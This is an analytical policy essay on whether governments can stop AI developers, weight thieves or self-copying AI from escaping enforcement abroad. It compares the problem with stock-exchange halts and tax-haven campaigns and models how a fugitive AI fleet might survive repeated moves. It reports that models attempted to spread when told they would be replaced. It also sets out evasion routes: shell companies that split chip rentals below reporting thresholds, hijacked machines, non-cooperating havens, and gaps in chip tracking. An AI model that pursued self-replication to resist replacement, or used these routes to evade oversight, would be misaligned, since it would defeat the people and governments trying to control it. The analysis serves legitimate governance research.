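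A model that could spread might not try to. Air and colleagues note that researchers have prompted such attempts by telling models that they would be replaced. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the models it tested became much more capable between 2023 and 2025. But a criminal could tell an open model to spread, whether or not it would do so by itself.

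In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (roughly, pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

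This was a "relatively lightweight" review based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. The judgement covers one company's models and many kinds of harm besides self-replication, so it is weak evidence about a criminal using an open model. It could also go out of date quickly, because AI abilities are changing faster than the other factors.

Ten thousand H100-equivalents, only 0.05% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run roughly 600 to 1,250 copies of a trillion-parameter model. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, renting them would cost about $240 million a year. To rent them, an AI would need a large income, bank accounts and a company to sign the contracts. It could avoid the rent by taking over other people's machines, but the owners would try to recover them.

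If a catastrophically dangerous AI spread this way, governments would have few good options. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme measures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but says even these might not work. Some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

### Which is hardest to stop?

The answer depends on how much computing power the AI needs. These are rough judgements for late 2026:

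| | Developer | Customer or thief | AI copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely scale abroad | Hundreds of thousands of chips, if suppliers and a host country agree | A few chips, or thousands with a willing supplier | A handful of machines in tests |
| Visibility | Very high for the company, low for the weights | Low until it rents many chips or sells access | Low for one copy, higher as it spreads |
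| Dependence on intermediaries | Chip makers, cloud providers, banks | Slight for one copy, heavy for a thousand | Slight on stolen machines, heavy if it has to rent |
| Best chance to stop it | Before or during the move | Before it gets the weights | Before it spreads |

Governments have the most power over the AI's developer, the only party likely to move a whole AI business abroad. They have much less power over anyone who needs only a few copies of the AI.

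The categories can also overlap. If the US government blocked a developer's departure, some of its researchers might still leave, and Redwood Research accepts that the measures it describes probably wouldn't stop individuals from going abroad with their private money. If one of them took the weights, the group would be short of chips, as a thief would, but would know far better than most thieves how to improve the model. It would need a backer with a data center, which might be a government that wanted its own leading AI developer.

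## Can enforcement act as quickly as software moves?

Governments can enforce some rules within seconds if they agreed on them beforehand and somebody built the systems to do it. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Their present system can do this 15 seconds after the price hits a limit, but the exchanges and their regulator took almost three years to install it.

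### How stock exchanges learned to stop

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The E-mini, a widely traded contract on the future value of the S&P 500 index, fell 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In an account published by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, the futures exchange CME reported that at the worst moment the E-mini lost 12.75 points in about half a second, and almost half of that drop took only five thousandths of a second. CME's software then paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers came back and the price stabilised.

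The stock exchanges had nothing comparable for individual stocks. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them under its own rules, but traders could send their orders to other exchanges. The exchanges could halt the whole market only if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, and it fell only about 9%. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

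Explaining the crash took much less time than fixing the rules. Regulators released preliminary findings on 18 May and fuller ones on 30 September, as CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) records. The new halts arrived in stages, most of which SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) sets out:

| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
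| Exchanges start a simple trial halt for large companies' shares | June 2010 | About 5 weeks |
| Exchanges propose the present system | 5 April 2011 | 11 months |
| SEC approves it as a trial | 31 May 2012 | Just over 2 years |
| The system starts | 8 April 2013 | 2 years and 11 months |
| SEC makes it permanent | 11 April 2019 | Almost 9 years |

The system is called "limit up-limit down". The LULD Plan gives the example of a large company's share at $25:

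1. A central data service averages the share's price over the past five minutes, which gives $25.
2. It sets limits 5% below and above the average, at $23.75 and $26.25. Exchanges may not trade the share outside them.
3. If the lowest price that any seller is asking falls to $23.75, a 15-second clock starts.
4. If buyers accept all the offers at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues as normal.
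5. If any offers are left after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every American exchange. It can add another five minutes.

Usually the fifth step isn't necessary. The SEC cites analyses showing that more than 90% of these episodes end in less than five seconds.

The exchanges also made it easier to halt the whole market. Under the current triggers, listed in Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the day. The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

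An automatic rule can also make mistakes. If a share opened without an actual trade, the system sometimes used a bad starting price and paused trading unnecessarily. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent day, it paused some shares repeatedly. The exchanges corrected the first problem with one amendment and the second with two more, in November 2017. The SEC extended the trial six times before it was satisfied.

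### What would trigger a halt for AI?

AI has no obvious equivalent of the share price. Anyone can check whether a share has fallen 5%, but a data center running a dangerous model may use the same chips and about as much power as one running a harmless model. Exchanges can also stop all trades because they already handle every one, whereas no company handles all the world's AI.

Mistakes could be more serious too. Investors can usually put up with a needless five-minute pause, but a hospital might not be able to cope with the suspension of a model it relies on. For these reasons, most proposals for AI automate only part of the job, such as detecting a problem or delivering an order, and leave the decision to a person.

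### Cloud providers that know their customers

A company that rents its accelerators depends on a cloud provider, which can cut it off very quickly. A system for doing this might work as follows:

1. The provider checks who a new customer is and who ultimately owns it, much as banks must do for account holders.
2. It counts how many accelerators the customer is using.
3. If the customer passes a set number, the provider asks what the work is for and tells the authorities.
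4. An official who finds a serious danger sends a suspension order to every large provider at once.
5. The providers stop the customer's machines, block its logins and keep its files for investigators.

The last step could take minutes. The fourth step matters because a company suspended by one provider could start its model at another, just as traders in 2010 sent their orders to a different exchange.

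The United States has been trying to put the first step in place since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. Three years later, the department published a full proposal that would also have made providers report foreigners training certain powerful models. It had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 partly overlaps with that proposal, since it requires data centers to find out whether their big customers are Chinese. But it is a licensing rule and doesn't require providers to suspend anyone for running a dangerous model.

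Providers can see how many chips a customer rents, when it uses them, how it pays and how much data it sends. They normally can't see what a model outputs to its users, and many customers would leave if providers could. Monitoring by providers therefore works well for finding large operations but poorly for finding harmful ones.

A reporting threshold would also miss customers who divide their work. Suppose providers must report anyone renting 1,000 or more H200s, and one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs eight. A criminal group sets up ten shell companies, each of which rents 990 chips from a different provider. None of them reaches the threshold, but together they can run 1,230 copies. Providers would have to compare their customer records to notice this, and even then they might not recognise the common owner. Tax offices have had the same trouble identifying who owns the companies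 that hold bank accounts.

A company with its own data center has no cloud provider that could suspend it. Most of the burden would fall on honest customers and on small cloud companies, which would need staff to check documents. A start-up that had to wait two weeks for approval might reasonably choose a provider in a country without the rule.

### Chips that report where they are

Governments could also ask the chips themselves. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location checks as a key proposal for stopping smugglers. The most automatic version measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

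1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time the answer took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the answer sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

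Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Johor, and the chip answers a server in neighbouring Singapore in 2 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 200 km of the server. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. However, a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because it may just have a bad connection. A chip that doesn't answer at all could be stolen, broken or switched off. In either case somebody has to go and look, which takes days and requires the consent of the country concerned.

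No American law required these checks in early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill was due to include the Act. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

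Even if Congress passes the committee's version this month, the Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement, which might not take effect until December 2027, more than two and a half years after the bill was introduced. A June amendment from Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) would begin with a study of which mechanisms could work.

The law might not lead to automatic checks anyway. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lets the department choose among several methods, including pings like the one above, visits by auditors and certificates from American companies that control the chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections and doesn't say that they must be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has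 no legal training, but this weakness is clear from the wording.

The industry has sent mixed messages about whether tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Foster's account seems plausible, since the ping needs little more than a secure key and a clock, but a system that resists determined smugglers would be harder to build.

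Location checks would show whether a chip has left its approved building, but not whether someone is renting it remotely or what it is running. They would also miss older chips that can't run the software and chips from makers outside American control, such as Huawei. Chip makers and foreign data centers would bear most of the cost. Nvidia could also lose sales, because some buyers will suspect that a chip able to report its location can do other things without their knowledge. China's internet regulator summoned the company over this fear in July 2025.

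### Orders with a deadline

When evidence is on a server in another country, investigators traditionally ask that country's government for help. A prosecutor sends the request to the justice ministry at home, which forwards it to the ministry abroad. Officials there check the request and may need a court's approval before they contact the provider. The data then returns by the same route.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation cuts out most of these steps. Suppose a German prosecutor finds that a gang has used rented accelerators to commit fraud, and that the provider's EU office is in Ireland:

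1. The German authorities send a preservation order straight to the Irish office. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, and the authorities can add another 30.
2. They send a production order for the data, such as the customer's name and payment records.
3. The provider has 10 days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.
4. If it ignores the order, it can be liable for up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*. For a company with $100 billion in sales, that is $2 billion.

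These deadlines are much shorter than the times that the European Commission gave for the older routes when it proposed the system:

| Route | Time to get the data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary legal assistance between states | 10 months on average |
| Earlier EU procedure, the European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days |
| e-Evidence order | 10 days |
| e-Evidence order in an emergency | 8 hours |

An emergency order is therefore about 900 times faster than ordinary legal assistance. But it took more than eight years to introduce, even though the countries involved already shared a parliament and a court. The Commission proposed the regulation in April 2018, the EU adopted it in 2023, and it became applicable on 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, as McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains.

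Some EU states still weren't ready for the e-Evidence rules. In March 2026, the Commission sent formal notices to 22 states that had not reported putting the accompanying directive fully into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). A week before the start, most had still not finished, and ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* adds that the technical links and the rules for conflicts with American law were also unsettled. On the day the rules took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states. The eight-hour deadline may be hard to meet in those countries for a while.

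Investigators can use the orders to find out who is behind an AI workload, but not to stop it. The orders cover only data that the provider has already stored when the order is issued, according to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*. The EU would have to create a new kind of order to switch a model off. The eight-hour deadline is also long enough for a company to send a 1 TB model abroad 36 times over a 10 Gbps link.

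Service providers carry most of the burden. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) notes that a company can be covered without having servers in the EU or being incorporated there, and that parent companies outside the EU are in scope. A provider with no business in Europe can ignore the rules. Providers that are covered, including small ones, must have someone available at any hour to handle an emergency order.

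### How far has international agreement gone?

Each of these tools would work better if many countries adopted it, but governments can also act quickly alone. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) recounts that major governments responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, Brazil's chief prosecutor set the company a five-day deadline, and Britain and France investigated. xAI then blocked such images only in countries where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could still make them.

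Just Security proposes requiring national AI safety institutes, including China's, to share data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. It argues that states could set this up in months without a new treaty body. Governments would learn of incidents much sooner, but each would still have to decide for itself what to do.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to start talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year.

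That would be quick compared with the global standard for bank reporting, which took about a year and a half to agree, even with the G20's support, and another three years to produce its first exchanges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to keep up the pressure.

At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said this had to be a condition of the sale. A small country could write that into a contract without waiting for a treaty. The switch would protect people in Barbados who use the model, but the model would keep running everywhere else.

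Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, France had gathered signatures for the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises common methods for evaluating the most advanced models and early warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to having ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Stolen copies and open models downloaded by others are outside their control.

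The number of signatories depends on the date and the source. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. By 23 November, President Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

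The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration by 10 November, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. About 82% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and China, so the first governments to sign have direct power over less than a fifth of it. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help somewhat, since these companies run a lot of computing in the United States. But the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

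Macron wants acceptance of the principles to be a condition for selling in a market. In an article for UNU, Marwala suggests a similar idea, an auditable "governance passport" that records how a developer trained and tested its model. Either could pressure companies whose governments refuse to sign, provided those companies want European customers.

### Can anyone reach a provider that refuses?

All these measures are weak against the people most likely to run a dangerous model abroad, who will choose a provider that doesn't check customers, in a country that ignores foreign orders. An eight-hour deadline is useless against a company that doesn't respond. Stock exchanges solved this problem by halting a share everywhere in the country at once, but no authority can halt a workload in all the world's data centers.

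The usual reply is that governments can put the duty on a supplier further up the supply chain. A data center operator that defies the rules still needs accelerators, and a few companies supply almost all the leading ones. FATCA and the American remote-access rule both work this way.

This reply seems right about how far enforcement can reach, but cutting off a haven's supply of chips acts much more slowly than software moves. Suppose a haven has 100,000 accelerators when its suppliers cut it off, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. It still has 90,000 after one year and about 59,000 after five. The chips would be outdated by then, but the haven could run its existing models the whole time. The threat of a cutoff works much better on a country that hasn't yet decided whether to become a haven.

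Suppliers could act faster if they built the restriction into each chip before selling it. A chip might need a new digital licence every 30 days to keep working, so a haven whose licences were not renewed would lose the use of its accelerators within a month, even if its government objected. Requiring such licences would take another law, because the Chip Security Act would require only a way to verify whether chips have been diverted. The new chips would also take years to replace the old ones.

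Licensed chips would carry their own risks. Anyone who stole the licensing keys might be able to keep forbidden chips running or shut down legitimate ones, and few governments would want a foreign country to be able to shut down the chips their hospitals and banks depend on. Some would buy Huawei's weaker chips instead, which would give them much less computing power but put them beyond the reach of American suppliers.

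If a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world, even a monthly licence could be too slow. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a preliminary RAND study that Barnett cites, considers countering such an AI with specialised AI, an internet shutdown or electromagnetic pulses. Some of these last resorts could do enormous damage themselves.

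## Does the speed gap break the corporate precedent?

Depositors and multinational firms had years to get away from tax offices, and governments still recovered some of the money. The argument that AI would do better has five steps:

1. Governments caught up with firms because the things firms needed stayed in one place long enough.
2. An AI can leave a country before its government acts.
3. It can start work again somewhere else.
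4. Each new haven forces governments into another round of negotiations.
5. So an AI that keeps moving stays ahead of them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the other claims aren't all true of the same thing. A file of weights can be sent abroad in minutes, but a fleet of a hundred thousand copies needs somewhere to run before it can restart.

### Money moved quickly too

Bank deposits are evidence against the idea that governments caught up because what they were pursuing stayed in one place. When the OECD published its first report in 1998, depositors could already move money from Zurich to Singapore in a day. Governments never learned to act faster than that, and instead made the banks report their customers.

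Suppose a French resident moves €10 million from Switzerland to Jersey, then to Hong Kong, then to Singapore, all in one year. If all four take part in the Common Reporting Standard, whichever bank holds the money on 31 December reports it to France. Fifty more transfers between those places wouldn't prevent that. The owner could still avoid being reported by using a country outside the system, concealing their ownership through a company or buying an asset the rules left out, but none of these methods depends on moving quickly.

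More accurately, governments regained control when the activity depended on a business they could reach. FATCA worked because foreign banks needed American investments no matter how often their customers moved.

The owner of a data center that hosts a fugitive AI would depend on outsiders too. The times below are rough judgements:

| What the host needs | Who could withhold it | When the host would feel the loss |
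|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | The United States, through chip designers and manufacturers | When it wants to expand or replace old chips |
| Payments from foreign customers | The United States, through banks that do business there | Within days or weeks |
| An internet connection | Network operators in other countries | At once, if all of them cooperate |
| Electricity and buildings | Mainly the host's own government | Never, if that government is on its side |
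| The model's weights | Nobody, once it has a copy | Never |

The United States has a lot of influence over the payments. Redwood Research points out that essentially every major global bank wants to do business there, so all of them would be off-limits to a developer that had fled. It also notes that the US government has used secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, to make the EU comply with American sanctions on Iran.

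The comparison with banking is weaker for chips. An international bank needs dollars every day, but a data center needs new accelerators only every few years and can keep using its old ones in the meantime, as long as it can pay its bills. The comparison therefore fits a host that sells AI services abroad better than one that a government runs for its own purposes.

An AI acting alone would also have trouble with money. Black and colleagues found that leading models were good at using cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency, but completely failed a test based on banks' identity checks. Newer models may do better, and a human accomplice could pass the checks for them, so governments shouldn't count on this obstacle lasting.

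### Leaving the country but not the customers

It's broadly true that an AI can leave before a government acts, at least if "an AI" means the weights.

People made a similar argument about the early internet. Jack Goldsmith's 1998 article *Against Cyberanarchy* gives the example of an online bookseller that sends *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to two customers, one in Singapore and one in London, whose email addresses don't show where they live. Sceptics of internet regulation claimed that the seller could easily evade both countries' laws by sending the book from somewhere their courts couldn't reach. Goldsmith disagreed and thought the traditional tools of jurisdiction were adequate.

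Governments have since found plenty of ways to put pressure on distant websites. They fine companies with local offices, order internet providers to block sites and tell payment firms to stop serving them. An AI company that moved its model from California to a haven would face the same pressure and could lose most of its income, because most of its customers would still be in countries with working courts and banks.

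This doesn't help against somebody who uses the model to break into computers, because a hacker's victims, unlike customers, don't have to agree to a payment.

### How much survives each move?

Suppose 100,000 copies have to leave a country, and only a fifth of them find free accelerators at the next place. The same thing happens at every later move. Then:

copies left = 100,000 × 0.2^(number of moves)

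After three moves, 800 copies are left, or 0.8% of the original population. If moving reduces the population this much, an AI that keeps moving will soon have very few copies left.

But the copies that survive can earn or steal money and get more chips. If the population multiplies by some number *g* before governments force the next move, the formula becomes:

copies left = 100,000 × (0.2 × g)^(number of moves)

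The table counts the copies at the end of each round, after one move and the regrowth that follows it.

| Growth between moves | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Doubles once | 40,000 | 16,000 | 6,400 |
| Doubles twice | 80,000 | 64,000 | 51,200 |
| Doubles three times | 160,000 | 256,000 | 409,600 |

The result reverses when the population grows more than fivefold between moves, because only a fifth of it survives each move. Fivefold growth takes about 2.3 doublings. OpenAI's computing power has been doubling about every six months, and at that pace the population would recover in about 14 months. If governments forced it to move every year, it would shrink by a fifth from one move to the next, but if they took two years, it would more than triple.

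Slow enforcement by governments matters because it gives the population more time to rebuild before it must move again. Cutting the time to copy the weights from a day to a minute would hardly change anything in the table.

A fugitive AI probably couldn't grow as quickly as OpenAI, which has investors and can buy chips legally. If its population doubled every two years, governments could take about 4.6 years between moves without falling behind. FATCA took about four years to go from law to operation, so even a response that slow might be enough. It would be too slow if the population doubled every year.

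### When a fifth is the wrong number

A fixed survival rate simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic, because a haven has room for a certain number of copies, not a certain percentage. Suppose every haven has room for 20,000. The first move cuts the population from 100,000 to 20,000, and all 20,000 survive the second and third moves because they fit in the next havens. A population of 100 copies would never shrink, because it would fit in every haven.

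The fleet would shrink to 800 only if each haven were smaller than the last or governments caught most of the copies every time. The calculation is therefore a decent guide to what happens to a large fleet at its first move, but it overstates how easily governments could remove what is left.

The survival rate might also rise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if AI systems replicate and adapt, the copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the others. If the survival rate rose from 20% at the first move to 40% at the second and 60% at the third, 4,800 copies would be left instead of 800.

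Selection only works if the copies differ, though. A hundred thousand copies of the same weights with the same instructions differ little in useful ways, unless somebody retrains them or they keep changing their own software. Governments also learn from each attempt. After one raid, investigators know which shell companies and suppliers the copies used.

### Closing havens one by one

If governments need four years to close a haven, and a fugitive can use five in turn, closing all five takes 20 years. The total time grows in proportion to the number of havens. This is the worst case for governments, and the OECD's treaty campaign faced some of the same difficulty.

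The last havens may also be the hardest to close. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models two havens that compete for foreign money. Some customers are loyal to one haven, perhaps because they speak its language, and others choose the haven with the lower fee. A high-tax country can pay the havens to give up the business, either through a joint offer that takes effect only if both accept or through separate offers made one after the other.

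Putting invented numbers into their formulas shows the difference. Each haven has $10 billion of loyal money, another $20 billion goes to the cheaper one, and the highest fee that customers will accept is 10%:

1. While both havens are open, they compete for the $20 billion, and each can expect to earn $1 billion.
2. A joint offer therefore costs $1 billion for each, or $2 billion in total. Neither can hold out in the hope of being the only haven left.
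3. If the country makes separate offers, the first haven still accepts $1 billion.
4. The second now has no competitor. It can charge 10% on $30 billion, so it wants $3 billion to close, and the total rises to $4 billion.

In the model, the country never finds it worthwhile to pay to close the havens separately. Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that early successes can be misleading, because each closure makes the remaining havens' business more profitable. If a joint deal is impossible, they recommend starting with the most successful haven. Konrad and a co-author later found that worldwide tax coordination is least likely when countries negotiate in sequence and the most unpredictable one comes last.

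The model leaves out two important things, divisions among the high-tax countries and threats against the havens. Its high-tax countries act as one player, whereas the real OECD campaign lost American support in 2001. They also pay the havens to cooperate. Elsayyad and Konrad chose payments mainly to keep the analysis simple, but a credible threat to several havens at once can work very quickly, as the G20 showed in 2009.

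Banks in a tax haven can accept almost any amount of money from customers who have lost their old haven, but data centers in an AI haven can't run more copies than their chips can hold. The last AI haven could charge very high rents, but it wouldn't have room for everybody. Its operators would want to spend the profits on more chips, and a rule on chip suppliers could stop them.

### One rule for all the havens

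A rule on a shared supplier covers all the havens at once, so the time it takes to agree the rule and put it into effect doesn't depend on how many havens there are. If it would take four years with five havens, it would also take four years with fifty.

The rule doesn't remove chips that the havens already have, however. Assume, as before, that a tenth of a haven's remaining chips fail each year. It would take about 15 years for them to fall to a fifth of the original number. Adding the four years for installation gives:

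| Number of defiant havens | Closing them one by one | Supplier rule, until a fifth of the chips are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 19 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 19 years |
| 10 | 40 years | 19 years |

Waiting for a few determined havens' chips to wear out is therefore no faster than negotiating with them. Supplier rules work much better on countries such as Malaysia, which want more chips and may change their policies long before their old chips wear out.

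A supplier rule would also stop a defiant haven's computing capacity from growing while capacity elsewhere grew. Its existing chips could still do damage, but they would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. That weakens the claim that governments must start over with each new haven, most clearly for places that haven't yet bought many chips.

### Damage that a late rule can't undo

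Tax is an easy test of slow enforcement because a tax office that finds a hidden account after eight years can often still collect the money, sometimes with interest and a penalty. The corporate precedent mostly concerns losses of this kind, so we can learn little from it about irreversible harms.

Fraud is somewhere in between. Suppose 1,000 copies each steal $1,000 a day. If nothing else stops them, the total depends on how soon the authorities do:

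| Time until the copies stop | Comparable real case | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Anthropic switching off two models after an order | $1 million |
| 141 days | The second round of US sanctions on Aeza's network | $141 million |
| 4 years | FATCA, from law to operation | About $1.5 billion |

Victims and banks would presumably learn to defend themselves, so the real total would rise more slowly. But much of the money would never be recovered. For a crime like this, every month by which governments speed up enforcement helps, even if they can't prevent the first theft.

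Some harms don't build up gradually. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. Somebody could share the design very widely, so the harm could be far out of proportion to the number of copies of the model that produced it. If one copy finished the design in an afternoon, shutting it down that evening wouldn't get the design back. An eight-hour deadline or a supplier rule would help little unless it had already kept the model from people who would misuse it.

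The corporate precedent seems least useful for irreversible harms. Governments could fail to stop tax evaders for twenty years and then recover a good part of what they were owed, but later enforcement couldn't undo an engineered epidemic.

### How far could AI advance during a negotiation?

AI also improves while governments are talking. METR measures this with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons, mostly for software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. For a negotiation that takes two years:

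number of doublings = 24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7

growth = 2^6.7 ≈ 100 times

This calculation is not a forecast. Over the four years that FATCA took, it gives 13 doublings and growth of about 10,000 times, which is a good reason to be careful with it.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of 10% either way would mean 6.1 to 7.4 doublings in two years, or growth of 67 to 170 times. The horizons of individual models are less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3.

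It's harder to say what seven doublings would mean in practice, because doublings don't measure progress in equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a tenfold increase.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. A constant gap wouldn't affect the number of doublings, since both figures would grow at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so AI's ability to do messy real work may be growing more slowly than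 the benchmark suggests.

Even if the trend continued, an escaped model wouldn't automatically become a hundred times more capable. Its weights stay the same unless somebody trains them further, which takes chips. Most of the progress would happen at companies with large fleets of chips, and the people defending banks and hospitals could use the newer models. An escaped model might therefore be less of a threat after two years than when it escaped.

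Tax officials had time to settle the details because a shell company in 2017 worked in much the same way as one in 1998. Negotiators working on AI might spend two years agreeing on rules for today's models, and by the time they finished, a newly stolen model could do far more. A fixed limit on computing power would also go out of date, because each year developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability.

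### The best case for control

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are detectable because they need so much power and cooling. Their owners can exclude unwanted users by disconnecting them. Officials can count the chips and measure their performance. Only a few companies can make the best chips.

A chip also can't be put to two uses at once. If a thief copies a company's weights, both can run the model, but nobody else can use the chips the thief is using. An AI that hijacks other people's machines would slow the owners' work. Sastry and colleagues suggest that owners could detect intruders by monitoring energy and computing use, then expel them.

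Their main answer to the speed problem is to act earlier, while the model is still training in a large data center. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers of typical hyperscaler size existed in 2023. If officials stop a dangerous model from being trained, there are no weights to copy, so it doesn't matter how quickly a file can cross a border. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly controls some of the ingredients for chemical weapons.

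This seems to be the best reply to the claim that AI will always stay ahead. But it requires officials to recognise that a model will be dangerous before it exists, or at least before the developer finishes testing it. It also wouldn't help if somebody stole a model that a developer had trained legally.

Sastry and colleagues say it is "extremely difficult" to detect which computers are running a single copy, and they don't promise control over every copy. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the rules, partly to protect privacy. They also warn that heavy use of these controls gives people a reason to evade them and countries a reason to develop their own chips. If enough countries did, governments would lose the shared supplier that the approach depends on.

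### The best case that AI is different

The other side can point out that states have a poor record of controlling information. Sastry and colleagues mention the US government's failure to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A model's weights are a much larger file than a description of RSA, but they are just as easy to copy perfectly. Governments have not faced this problem with multinational firms, which can't be copied like files.

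Nussbaum notes that whistleblowers and journalists play a key part in exposing offshore finance, and expects the same for AI. But a small group running a stolen model might have no employees who could report it.

Governments may not cooperate well enough to close the havens, either. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect "strategic fragmentation" in AI regulation, in which countries insist on independence in the areas they care about most, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate only where the benefits are clear. They think global harmonisation is unlikely in the short to medium term because AI is too closely tied to geopolitical competition.

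Fragmentation could give a fugitive more places to go, particularly if countries build data centers to be free of American control. But a government that spends billions on independence probably also wants to decide who uses the machines.

The case that the speed gap breaks the corporate precedent is strong for anyone who needs few chips and can do serious harm before the authorities act. It is much weaker for an AI business that wants to keep growing. People who predict that AI operations will escape enforcement and people who expect control over chips to prevent this are often talking about operations of very different sizes.

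### Small operations, large fleets and their hosts

The host country's attitude matters as much as size does. A cooperative host here is one that will carry out a reasonable foreign request. These are again rough judgements:

| | Cooperative host | Haven |
|---|---|---|
| A few copies | Officials can stop them within days of finding them, but may never find them | They can probably run for years |
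| A large fleet | Officials can find it easily and stop it within days | It can keep running on the chips it has, but struggles to get more |

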